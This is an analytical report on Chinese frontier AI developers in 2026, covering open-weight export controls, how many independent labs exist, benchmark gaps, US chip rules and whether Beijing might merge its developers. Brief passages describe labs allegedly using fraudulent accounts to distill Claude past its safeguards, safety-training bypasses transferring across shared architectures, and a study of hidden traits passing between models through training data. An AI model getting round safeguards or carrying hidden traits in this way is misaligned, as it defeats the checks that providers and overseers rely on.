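Until October, a developer could usually publish a model's weights just by uploading them. Now it has to register first if the release contains a listed technology that is not yet public. Under the draft, it would also need an automatic licence, though the spokesperson promised that it could export almost as soon as it had declared the release. The immediate effect would be a little more paperwork. Officials already learn of such releases in advance through registration, but a licence would also give them a procedure for stopping one.

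Officials would have only one chance to review an open release, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This gives a cautious official a reason to want more time. The ordinary procedure for restricted technology allows 30 working days for a first decision and another 15 for the licence, or about nine weeks. It also assumes that the exporter will sign a contract with a particular foreign recipient, which makes little sense when anyone can download the model. Officials would need a new procedure to examine open releases properly.

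The CAC's filing regime began as a simple notification, which officials later tightened. The commerce ministry could similarly tighten this procedure, with little change to the catalogue, by ending automatic treatment for models above a certain capability.

Export controls that ended open releases would also hurt Chinese developers, because a company cannot easily publish weights in China while keeping them from users abroad. Newcomers now download a leader's model, study its technical paper and test their own ideas on it before they pay for a large training run. Moonshot did its own pre-training for Kimi K2 in 2025, but it based the model's architecture closely on DeepSeek's V3. Without such releases, each developer would have to repeat more of the others' experiments. Alibaba and ByteDance could afford this more easily than a start-up could, so the controls would probably leave fewer viable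 developers.

A start-up might earn more and survive longer by selling access to a closed model, because open weights bring in little direct income. But it would have to persuade customers to pay while larger companies could offer their models below cost, so keeping models closed would help only the start-ups that were already ahead.

Open release also brings China foreign users and influence. A German manufacturer that would never send its designs to a server in Hangzhou, as online access requires, can run Qwen on its own machines, and its engineers then build their software around it. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the draft was partly meant to encourage open source and sharing, and promised easier exports within the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. After the Manus order, Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition* likewise argued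 that Beijing was not stopping AI companies from going abroad.

The draft's terms agree with these statements, which suggests they are more than diplomacy. Officials could have restricted open releases in October but chose the lightest form of licence available. Their position could change as models become more dangerous. AsiaOne reports that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos have worried Beijing, and an official who feared that a Chinese model could do the same would find it hard to approve the release of its weights.

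Chinese developers may stop releasing model weights before officials order them to. Alibaba released the weights of many Qwen models in 2025 but withheld those of Qwen3-Max, its largest model that year. A company that has spent billions of yuan on training has commercial reasons not to give the model to competitors.

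## How many independent frontier developers China has

China had about nine independent frontier developers in early December 2026, on a fairly generous definition. No Chinese company met a strict definition, and only Moonshot and Alibaba had models near the best American ones. State-run developers were further behind. Some companies have dropped out since 2023, but others have joined, and the total has barely changed. American restrictions that took hold in late 2026 could push some developers out.

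### A counting rule

A company counts here if:

- it does its own pre-training, and does not build its flagship on another company's weights
- it has released a flagship since December 2025
- its best public model is within a stated distance of the world's best public model.

The last condition decides most cases. There is no correct distance, so any count needs to come with its cut-off.

Two independent rankings help measure the gap. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing company, gives each model a single score based on nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. On the Arena website, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家, which summarises Arena's rankings every week, cautions that the rankings reflect users' preferences and are not an absolute measure of ability.

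| Developer | Latest flagship (2026) | Artificial Analysis score (best model: 58) | Arena overall | Arena web design | Arena agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | 46 | 22* | 17 | 24 |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max, November | 43 | 26* | 9 | 18 |
| DeepSeek | V4, April; V4.1 Flash, October | 32 | – | 23 | – |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.4, November | 32* | 30* | – | – |
| Tencent | Hy4, November | – | – | 26 | 21 |
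| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6 | – | – | 30 | 30 |
| MiniMax | M3, by June | – | – | – | – |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.0, February | – | – | – | – |
| Meituan | LongCat 2.0, June | – | – | – | – |

An asterisk marks a result for an earlier model from the same developer. A dash means the model has no score or is outside the top 30, the only part of the ranking that IT之家 published. The Arena places are for 16–22 November. Qwen4-Max's score comes from TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and the other scores are from 27 October, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led. Anthropic has since released a newer model, so the Chinese developers may be further behind than the table suggests.

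The last three rows rest on other evidence. In June MiniMax's M3 scored 44 on an older version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). This matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro and was one point ahead of Moonshot's model at the time. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 quickly became one of the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers rent access to many companies' models. Foreign testers see less of ByteDance's language models because it sells them mainly inside China. But it has one of the country's largest computing budgets, so a count without it would be of little use to a regulator.

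| Cut-off | Developers that pass | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points of the best Artificial Analysis score | None | 0 |
| Within 12 points | Moonshot | 1 |
| Within 15 points | Moonshot and Alibaba | 2 |
| Within 26 points | The same two, DeepSeek and Z.ai | 4 |
| In the top 30 of any of the three Arena rankings | The same four, Tencent and Xiaomi | 6 |
| Other recent evidence of a strong model | The same six, MiniMax, ByteDance and Meituan | 9 |
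| No limit on distance | The same nine, Baidu, StepFun, Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime | About 14 |

The step from nine to fourteen is a matter of judgement, and Baidu is the closest omission.

### How the choice of test changes the count

The count also depends on which version of the index is used. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the previous version and ranked fourth of 215 models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It was three points behind the leader on that version and 12 points behind on the new one. A cut-off of five points behind the leader would have included Moonshot under the old version and no Chinese developer under the new one, even though no model had changed.

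Most of the new index uses questions or answers that the testers keep private, so developers can't have trained on them. That may explain part of the wider gap. Another part comes from harder science tasks. On a test of scientific research in a computer terminal, Moonshot's Kimi scored 34% and the best American model 63%. But Kimi came first in the world on one of the nine tests, the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, and DeepSeek beat it on another coding test. A government worried about AI-assisted hacking might count Moonshot as a frontier developer for its coding alone.

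*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in time, by finding when a closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, since Anthropic had reached the same level in early September. There is no equivalent figure for the other Chinese developers' current models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap could be longer.

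The gap looks smaller on Arena, though it has grown. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the best Chinese model in both early September and late November, but it fell from 12th to 22nd overall as new American models overtook it. Its rating barely changed, from 1489 to 1488, while the leader's rose from 1507 to 1527. Arena's ratings work like those in chess, so the resulting 39-point gap means that users would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time.

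Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that dozens of Chinese companies are producing competitive models, while the American frontier is largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This compares a loose count of Chinese developers with a strict count of American ones. Gul's list of American model-makers also includes xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, for a total of seven. China has about fourteen by the same loose standard, not dozens, and at most two by the strict one. Gul is right that China has more capable developers than the United States, but fewer of them are near the frontier.

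### Two companies out, two in

In 2023 so many Chinese companies announced language models that the press called it the "war of a hundred models". Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, counted 238 models by that October, up from 79 in June, and called the duplication a waste of resources. Most were small or adapted from other developers' models. By spring 2024, about fourteen companies were pre-training large general-purpose models: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, DeepSeek and six well-funded start-ups known as the "six tigers" (Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI).

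China lost an independent AI start-up in June 2023, when Meituan bought Light Year for about 2 billion yuan. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of Meituan, had set up the company early that year to build a Chinese rival to OpenAI, but he fell ill within months.

Competition then made training harder to pay for. In May 2024 DeepSeek set off a price war in which Alibaba cut some of its prices by up to 97%. In January 2025 Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, confirmed that his company would stop trying to train the largest models. Much of its pre-training team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba, and 01.AI went on to sell business software that ran on DeepSeek's models. Baichuan turned to medicine and in August 2025 released a medical model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Both companies survived, but neither still had its own line of frontier models.

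Two larger companies, Xiaomi and Meituan, took their place. Xiaomi, best known for its phones, released its first MiMo model in 2025, and within 12 months the series accounted for nearly a fifth of all use on OpenRouter, according to Gul. Xiaomi charges very little for MiMo, so this share reflects popularity more than ability. Chang (2026) reports in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that Xiaomi, Alibaba and DeepSeek all had models with more than a trillion parameters by June 2026. Gul dates Meituan's entry to June 2026, but the company had released an earlier LongCat model in September 2025. He also says that Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. If so, a newcomer with enough money can move to domestic hardware.

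More companies may follow. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compared three new entrants to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash building language models from scratch. Xiaomi fits the comparison to Apple, Meituan fits the one to DoorDash, and the games company is probably miHoYo, the maker of Genshin Impact.

The total has stayed at about fourteen, but companies that can pay for training from their phone and food delivery businesses have replaced start-ups that depended on investors. In March 2025 Lee predicted that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would come to dominate Chinese models, but twenty months later Moonshot had the highest Chinese score on the Artificial Analysis index.

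Two of the remaining start-ups raised money by listing in Hong Kong. Z.ai raised about $560 million on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax raised about $620 million a day later. Z.ai's proceeds equalled roughly a year's losses at the rate of early 2025, when it lost 2.4 billion yuan in six months on revenue of 191 million yuan. A listing lets a company raise more from investors later, but only while they remain interested in AI.

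### State-run developers

The Chinese state also has its own developers, but none is close to the frontier. China Telecom trains the TeleChat models, and China Mobile trains the Jiutian models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, publishes the InternLM and Intern series. None of the three appears in the Arena rankings that IT之家 published in November.

Lack of computing power doesn't fully explain this. In September 2024 China Telecom released TeleChat2, a model with 115 billion parameters that it had trained on 10 trillion tokens using Chinese chips. By the rule of thumb used earlier for DeepSeek's V3, training it took about 6.9×10^24 operations, twice as many as V3 needed, yet V3, released three months later, was a far stronger model. China Telecom showed it could run a large training job on domestic hardware well before most private companies tried, but it got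 much less out of its computing power than DeepSeek did.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a stronger research group, but its large scientific model Intern-S1, released in July 2025, is built on Alibaba's Qwen3. The model therefore fails the first condition of the counting rule.

No independent tester has published an estimate of how many months or years these three lag. Their absence from the rankings and the TeleChat2 example suggest that they trail China's private leaders by at least a year, and so trail the best American models by more. China Telecom and China Mobile, which have both invested in DeepSeek and sell its models, do not seem to expect their own models to catch up soon.

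### How independent the lineages are

Two models pre-trained separately are not necessarily independent, because developers can share designs and training data. Developers are also occasionally accused of copying each other's weights. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared statistical patterns inside Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with those in an Alibaba Qwen model. It reported a correlation of 0.927 and concluded that Huawei had started from Alibaba's weights. Huawei denied this and said it had trained the model itself on Ascend chips. Outsiders could make the comparison only because both companies had published their weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported that Alibaba has kept that 2.4-trillion-parameter model closed, so outsiders could not test it the same way.

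Shared model designs are common and relatively easy to confirm. Moonshot based the architecture of Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's V3, and 01.AI used Meta's Llama architecture for its first model in 2023 but trained its own weights. Models that share an architecture can share its weaknesses. For instance, a method for making one model ignore its safety training may need little change to work on the other.

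Through distillation, the Chinese developers learn from the same American models. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and that MiniMax had collected most of them. Some evidence now comes from outside Anthropic too. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with Z.ai's plans said that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay its next flagship model. Safeguards could delay Z.ai only if it had been relying on American models' answers.

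In the 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's output, such as lists of numbers, could pick up a trait like a fondness for owls even after they had removed any visible trace of it. This happened when both models had started from the same base model, but generally not when they had started from different ones. A Chinese developer that pre-trains its own models should therefore be fairly safe from hidden traits in Claude's answers, though its models would still learn any errors the answers openly contain.

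The other study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, is less reassuring. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Nine Chinese lineages would therefore give a country far fewer than nine independent chances to avoid a given error.

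A regulator who needs to reach everyone in charge of a frontier model should still count about nine developers, possibly fewer, depending on how much influence Alibaba and Tencent have over the start-ups they part-own. The count is lower for someone who hopes that different models will fail in different ways, but nobody has measured how much lower.

### Counting by computing power

A simple count treats a company with 300,000 accelerator cards and one with 3,000 as equals. Economists deal with the same problem in other industries by calculating an effective number. Here the calculation uses each developer's share of the computing power available for training:

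effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

Five developers with 20% each give an effective number of five. If their shares are unequal, the number is lower, because squaring gives extra weight to the largest. With shares of 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10%, the squares (0.16, 0.0625, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.01) add up to 0.265, so the effective number is 1 ÷ 0.265, or about 3.8.

The shares in this table are hypothetical.

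| Shares of training compute | Developers | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10% | 5 | 3.8 |
| 70, 15, 5, 5 and 5% | 5 | 1.9 |
| 70, 20 and 10% | 3 | 1.9 |

The effective number halves between the first and second rows because one developer has pulled ahead, even though no developer merges or closes. The third row has only three developers, but the result is almost the same as with five. Once one company has 70% of the computing power, the number of small rivals makes little difference to this measure. Concentration can therefore rise substantially without a merger, and a government that wanted one dominant developer would not have to close the others.

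Nobody can calculate the real figure for China because the companies don't publish how much computing power they use for training. DeepSeek's planned Huawei cluster would raise its share considerably. The small, equal H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August probably changed little.

The measure also doesn't account for Alibaba's part ownership of Moonshot, or for several developers training their models on Claude's outputs. And it overrates companies that use their computing power badly, as China Telecom seems to have done with TeleChat2.

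### Pressure from the United States in late 2026

Chinese developers that could not get enough Nvidia chips at home have rented them abroad, often in South-East Asia. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route by requiring suppliers to get licences before giving Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times cited a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. It also reported that data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

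OpenAI and Anthropic have meanwhile made distillation harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described the two clampdowns together as a threat to methods Chinese developers have long relied on.

Most of what is known about the effects comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, cited by the Business Times. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing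 power.

Longer intervals would put Moonshot much further behind. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better model replaces it:

- with a new release after six months, the gap would peak at 64 + 182 = 246 days, or about eight months
- with a new release after 12 months, it would peak at 64 + 365 = 429 days, or about 14 months.

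If the interval exceeded a year, Moonshot would temporarily fail the second condition of the counting rule, even though it was still training models. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models in general could fall up to nine months behind.

These reports describe delays and expectations, and no developer has dropped out because of the rule. The anonymous sources may also have reasons to exaggerate, since a Chinese developer may want Beijing to release Nvidia chips and an American laboratory may want its safeguards to look effective. Alibaba and Tencent both launched flagship models in November, and *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) relays Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-Max beats both Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests. But the two companies probably did most of the training before the rule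 took effect, so their next models will be better evidence of its effect.

The pressure is greatest on Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, which have fewer other sources of chips than the internet groups or DeepSeek. If the restrictions force companies out of frontier development, these start-ups will probably be the first to leave.

### Exits caused by scarcity and exits caused by Beijing

So far there is no public evidence that Beijing has forced a frontier developer to stop. Light Year's founder stepped down because of illness. 01.AI and Baichuan could not keep up with training costs while competitors cut prices or gave models away. In each case the company's managers made the decision, and officials had no known part in it.

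The next exits may be harder to classify, because Beijing contributes to the chip shortage. If Moonshot stopped pre-training in 2027 because Washington had cut off its overseas computing power and Beijing was still holding H200s in Hong Kong, both governments would have caused the exit without necessarily wanting Moonshot in particular to fail.

Comparing similar companies would be more revealing. If all the start-ups struggled at once while officials kept H200s from everyone, scarcity would be the better explanation. If officials released chips to DeepSeek but refused them to Moonshot, when both could afford them and American rules allowed both purchases, that would suggest the state was choosing between them. Beijing could do this without an announcement, and the first public sign might be a missed release date.

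## Would Beijing merge its developers or keep them competing?

Some forecasters expect Beijing to gather researchers and chips around one company once its leaders take artificial general intelligence seriously. Others expect it to keep several companies competing, as it has in most industries that private firms lead. Events up to December 2026 fit the second forecast better. But in that period Chinese leaders mostly treated AI as one important technology among many, and they could change their minds.

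### The case for a single developer

The best-known forecast of consolidation is AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and its leading developer, a fictional company called DeepCent, is about six months behind the best American one. The general secretary has long preferred factories to software companies, but he begins to nationalise AI research after hawks in the Party warn that China can no longer ignore the race towards general intelligence.

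Companies first have to share what they know. Over the next year the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent, and officials build it a huge data centre and secure housing at the Tianwan nuclear power station. The collective gets almost half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80% of new chips go to the site.

At that rate, computing power would become concentrated very quickly. Suppose the collective starts with 50 units out of a national total of 100, and the total grows by 177% in a year, as the official figure did up to June 2026:

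- the collective would have 50 + (0.8 × 177) ≈ 192 units
- the country would have 100 + 177 = 277 units
- the collective's share would be 192 ÷ 277 ≈ 69%

If five other developers split the rest equally, the effective number of developers would fall from 3.3 to 2.0 within the year.

AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the later part, so the lack of public evidence that Beijing has started a merger counts against it. The forecast was closer on the chip shortage, the growing official interest and the giant cluster for a leading company, although DeepSeek is paying for its own cluster.

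The argument from chip scarcity does not depend on their dates. Nine developers that each pre-train their own models repeat many of the same experiments, which uses up chips that China is short of. In early 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented a debate about whether China was racing towards general intelligence. The sceptic cited an estimate that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them across small sites that often stood idle. He took this as a sign that nobody in China was betting on general intelligence. A planner could take the same estimate as a reason to pool the chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that is instead working around the shortage, for example through open models.

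Security could also lead officials to favour one developer. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of scenarios from July 2026, Irene Zhang imagines Z.ai building a model that finds software flaws as well as Anthropic's Mythos does. In her scenario, officials keep the full model for government and military use and let Z.ai sell a weakened version. They also "persuade" its rivals to hand over computing power. Zhang thinks a frontier model would be easier to hide than a mine or a factory, because outsiders can't tell which chips a data centre contains or how heavily they are used.

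Zhang defended this idea on *Kimi and Xi*, an episode of the podcast ChinaTalk, arguing that Beijing could risk taking one company's best model off the market because other developers would eventually match it. The national champion she describes therefore needs surviving rivals, whereas in AI 2027 the rivals lose their best researchers.

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, examines how official texts from 2017 to 2025 discuss artificial general intelligence. He concludes that the Party wants both to achieve it and to shape how companies align, deploy and export it. He places this within the "new national system", the Party's term for mobilising state bodies, laboratories and companies together. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's New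 National System*, companies in major state projects must contribute intellectual property to national pools. Applying this rule to training methods would be the first step of the merger described in *AI 2027*.

Johnson's evidence for a strong central ambition is better than his evidence for a merger. He expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to apply the breakthroughs at scale, and the programmes he lists belong to several cities, ministries and institutes.

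### The case for continued rivalry

In the "managed pluralism" Yu describes, the state supplies electricity, computing hubs, trained graduates and support for domestic chips. Most of these are useful to any developer, so the state would benefit less from providing them if only one developer remained.

Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, doubts that Beijing could impose order on the market even if it wanted to. He describes Chinese AI as a case of *neijuan* (involution), competition so fierce that it destroys everyone's profits. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and two years later DeepSeek announced a permanent 75% cut for V4-Pro. Companies offer millions to recruit each other's researchers. More than thirty provincial-level governments support their own favourites, sometimes including companies from other provinces. Anhui's AI plan gives regional competition,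 not national security, as the reason for its investments.

Beijing created many of the incentives for this rivalry, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. Local officials win promotion by delivering visible results in fields Beijing considers strategic. Provinces that want central money usually have to commit some of their own, and their officials then need a success to justify the spending. A merger would take that success away from every province except the one that hosted the champion.

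Local governments also put much of their effort into getting AI adopted. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) describes a strategy of spreading AI through the real economy as well as pursuing breakthroughs. Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan for making its model open source, but 5 million for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry. Officials with these priorities benefit from having several cheap suppliers.

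There is also no agreement in China about how to reach general intelligence. The heads of Moonshot and Z.ai believe in scaling up language models. Others think AI has to learn by acting in the physical world, an approach known as embodied AI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a test of this approach in Wuhan that involves Huawei and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with plans for a national rollout. According to American Affairs, the central government has not committed to any single approach. Merging the developers would probably force it to choose one.

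The best objection to a merger is that Beijing might choose the wrong company. The science ministry's 2017 national team was a poor guide to today's leaders. If officials had merged all the developers into Baidu in the spring of 2023, when its Ernie Bot was China's best-known answer to ChatGPT, Liang Wenfeng might never have founded DeepSeek that July.

Those who expect consolidation can answer that rivalry worked when developers needed few chips to compete. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 Nvidia chips. If a frontier model comes to need several hundred thousand, and officials control the supply, they may be able to equip only one or two developers properly. Cities can offer land and subsidies, but they can't import Nvidia's H200 chips. Cities may also have less money to spend, since the American research organisation RAND lists tighter public finances among the emerging constraints on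 Chinese industrial policy.

### Trains, cars, solar panels and chips

Beijing has ordered mergers before, including in high-speed rail. In 2000 the government split its rolling-stock company into two groups, CNR and CSR, to create competition. They later undercut each other for foreign contracts, and in June 2015 they merged into CRRC with the State Council's approval. The central government controlled both groups, and one national railway operator bought nearly all the high-speed trains sold in China. The technology had also stabilized, because Chinese factories had spent a decade mastering designs from Japan and Europe.

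The electric vehicle industry developed very differently. Central subsidies began in 2009, and local governments added their own. By 2019 nearly 500 companies had registered as electric vehicle makers, but only about 100 remained in 2023. Most of the failed companies had run out of money or customers. The consultancy AlixPartners counted 129 brands on sale in 2024, and expected only 15 to be financially viable by 2030. Its count is higher partly because one company can own several brands. In 2025 officials began a campaign against price wars, summoning carmakers and pressing them to pay their suppliers within 60 days.

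Beijing also considered merging carmakers, but even state ownership does not guarantee that a merger will happen. In February 2025 the state-owned groups behind Dongfeng and Changan announced restructuring plans that many people expected to end in a merger. By June the merger had been called off, and the government made Changan a separate central company.

China's solar industry has been through two shake-outs. In 2011 about 40 Chinese companies made polysilicon, the raw material for most solar panels. Prices then collapsed, and by early 2013 fewer than ten were still producing it. New investment led to another glut a decade later, and more than 40 solar companies went bankrupt, delisted or were bought between the start of 2024 and mid-2025. Late that year, leading polysilicon makers set up a joint company to help them reduce excess capacity. Officials wanted less capacity too, but in January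 2026 the market regulator warned the companies not to agree on prices or output.

The central government supported a few chip manufacturers from the start. The Big Fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. It put much of its money into a small group that included SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory-chip makers YMTC and CXMT, because a single advanced factory can cost tens of billions of yuan. Designing chips takes far less capital, and the number of design companies grew more than fivefold.

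| Industry | Main owners | Main buyers | Companies before | Companies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed trains | Central government | One national railway | 2 in 2014 | 1 in 2015 |
| Electric vehicles | Private investors and local governments | Millions of drivers | Nearly 500 in 2019 | About 100 in 2023 |
| Polysilicon | Mostly private investors | Solar manufacturers | About 40 in 2011 | Under 10 in early 2013 |
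| Big memory-chip projects | State funds and local governments | Electronics companies | 3 in 2016 | 2 after American sanctions in 2018 |
| Chip design | Mostly private investors | Electronics companies | About 680 in 2014 | Over 3,600 in 2024 |

The rail merger involved state ownership, a single buyer and mature technology, but ownership seems to matter most. In 2003 the central government's holding agency supervised 196 groups, and mergers have since helped reduce the number to about 100. Two of its steelmakers, Baosteel and Wuhan Iron and Steel, merged in 2016 even though steel has thousands of buyers. It is hard to find a case in which Beijing ordered an industry's privately controlled leaders to merge.

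None of the three conditions holds for AI. State-linked institutions own about 5% of DeepSeek, and almost none of that stake carries votes. Consumers, companies, ministries and foreign software developers all use Chinese models. The technology changes so fast that a leading model can be out of date within months. In ownership and customers, AI most resembles electric vehicles, batteries and solar power, and an article on interest.co.nz lists all four as fields led by private firms. But rising training costs are making AI more like chip manufacturing, where central government funding kept a few producers in business rather than just one.

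China's nuclear weapons programme of the 1950s and 1960s is an exception to the condition that the technology be mature. China had never built a bomb when it concentrated its scientists on the task, and it tested its first in 1964. The scientists already worked for the state, the military was the only customer, and other countries had shown that a bomb was possible. A military AI project would also have a single customer and foreign examples to follow, but most of the researchers it needed would work for private companies.

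### Three routes to one lineage

| Route | Law | Machines | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered merger | Owners' consent and merger review, or expropriation | Clusters with different chips and software | Rival teams under one management |
| Compute requisition | Informal guidance, contracts or emergency powers | Perhaps a third of national capacity | The champion's own researchers |
| State laboratory | Little new law | One large dedicated cluster | Leading researchers from every developer |

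Officials have no ordinary legal power to make two private companies merge. Liang controls about nine-tenths of DeepSeek's votes, so a merger would need his agreement. Alibaba, Tencent, Z.ai and MiniMax have public shareholders who would normally have to approve such a deal. The market regulator would also have to clear it. In 2021 the regulator blocked Tencent's plan to merge Huya and Douyu, China's two largest game-streaming sites. The constitution allows the state to expropriate private property in the public interest, with compensation. But taking over a company worth hundreds of billions of yuan might require a special law, and investors would worry that other companies could be next.

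Pressuring developers to merge would be easier than ordering them to. Officials could deny a struggling developer chips or a stock-market listing until its owners sold it, and Alibaba would be an obvious buyer for Moonshot. This would remove the weaker model families one at a time. It would not work well against Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance, which can pay for their own research.

Requisitioning compute would not change who owns the developers. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources once it has declared a mobilisation, but doing so would alarm other countries. In peacetime, officials would have to rely on window guidance (informal instructions to companies) and on the state telecoms operators' computers.

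The amount of computing power they would need can be estimated with the assumptions used earlier for Zhengzhou, a 90-day run at 35% of peak speed:

- every AI chip in China: 2,185 × 10^18 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 6 × 10^27 operations
- the largest American run, as estimated for mid-2026: about 2 × 10^27 operations
- share of national capacity needed to match it: 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 33%

Even if the Zhengzhou node and DeepSeek's planned cluster could work as a single cluster, they would provide only about a seventh of the computing power such a run needs. Officials would have to take the rest from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which use many of their machines to serve customers. Those companies would keep their researchers and could resume training when they got their machines back. The requisition would end their model lines only if it lasted long enough for their teams to break up.

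A state laboratory would need the least legal preparation. Beijing's city government and two ministries already back the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which works with Peking and Tsinghua universities. A frontier team can be as small as DeepSeek's was in early 2025, so a few hundred well-chosen people might be enough to staff the laboratory.

Recruiting researchers would be the difficult part. The laboratory would have to compete with private salaries or force people to join. Chinese researchers told Lily Ottinger, Zhang's colleague at ChinaTalk, that they believed deeply in open source, so many might dislike secret work. Zhang notes that China has few star researchers, that they know one another well, and that many have lived abroad, which makes the authorities wary of trusting them with secrets. In her scenario, officials therefore partly absorb Z.ai instead of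 building a laboratory from scratch. A new laboratory would increase the number of lineages unless it took so many people from other laboratories that they could not continue.

### What officials and advisers have said

Zhu Songchun, the computer scientist who founded the Beijing institute, made the clearest public call for a central project. In March 2023, as a member of the national political advisory body, he proposed giving general AI the same strategic importance as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme for nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. But Zhu doubts that large language models lead to general intelligence, so the project he wanted would probably have followed his own approach and left the language-model companies as they were.

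The Politburo mentioned developing general AI a month later. A People's Daily article then explained the term as AI that can do many tasks, unlike specialised systems, and described it as at an early stage. According to the sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate, the MIIT later included general AI in a funding round, but the projects aimed for data centres with only 1,024 processors by 2025. The national AI megaproject of 2017 had also spread about $300 million over dozens of small projects.

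Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who leads the Central Science and Technology Commission, later said that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". He was speaking about rivalry between countries, so this is only indirect evidence of whether Beijing would merge its own developers. Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Laboratory, who once briefed Xi on AI, sounded more urgent in February 2025. He called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition" and described a transition from weak to strong AI. ChinaTalk does not quote him calling for companies to merge.

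Other advisers care more about winning customers than about backing a single developer. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a Renmin University professor who often exchanges views with NDRC officials, proposes using subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, even at a loss. The state could fund one developer or several to carry out his plan, but several would give foreign customers more choice.

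Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 could support either forecast. He praised openness, but also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI "always remains under human control". He ended with a line from *Discourses on Salt and Iron* about adapting to circumstances. The book records a debate in 81 BC about how far the state should control those two profitable industries, and Zhang saw a parallel with AI, which is also mostly in private hands. But a classical quotation is weak evidence of policy, and this one would fit almost any later decision.

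### Whether a breakthrough or a crisis would change the choice

In July 2026, ChinaTalk's writers gave the following probabilities for what Beijing would do if a Chinese developer built a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

| Writer | Developer releases it as usual | Ministries and trusted companies get it first | State keeps the best version and backs one champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
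| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

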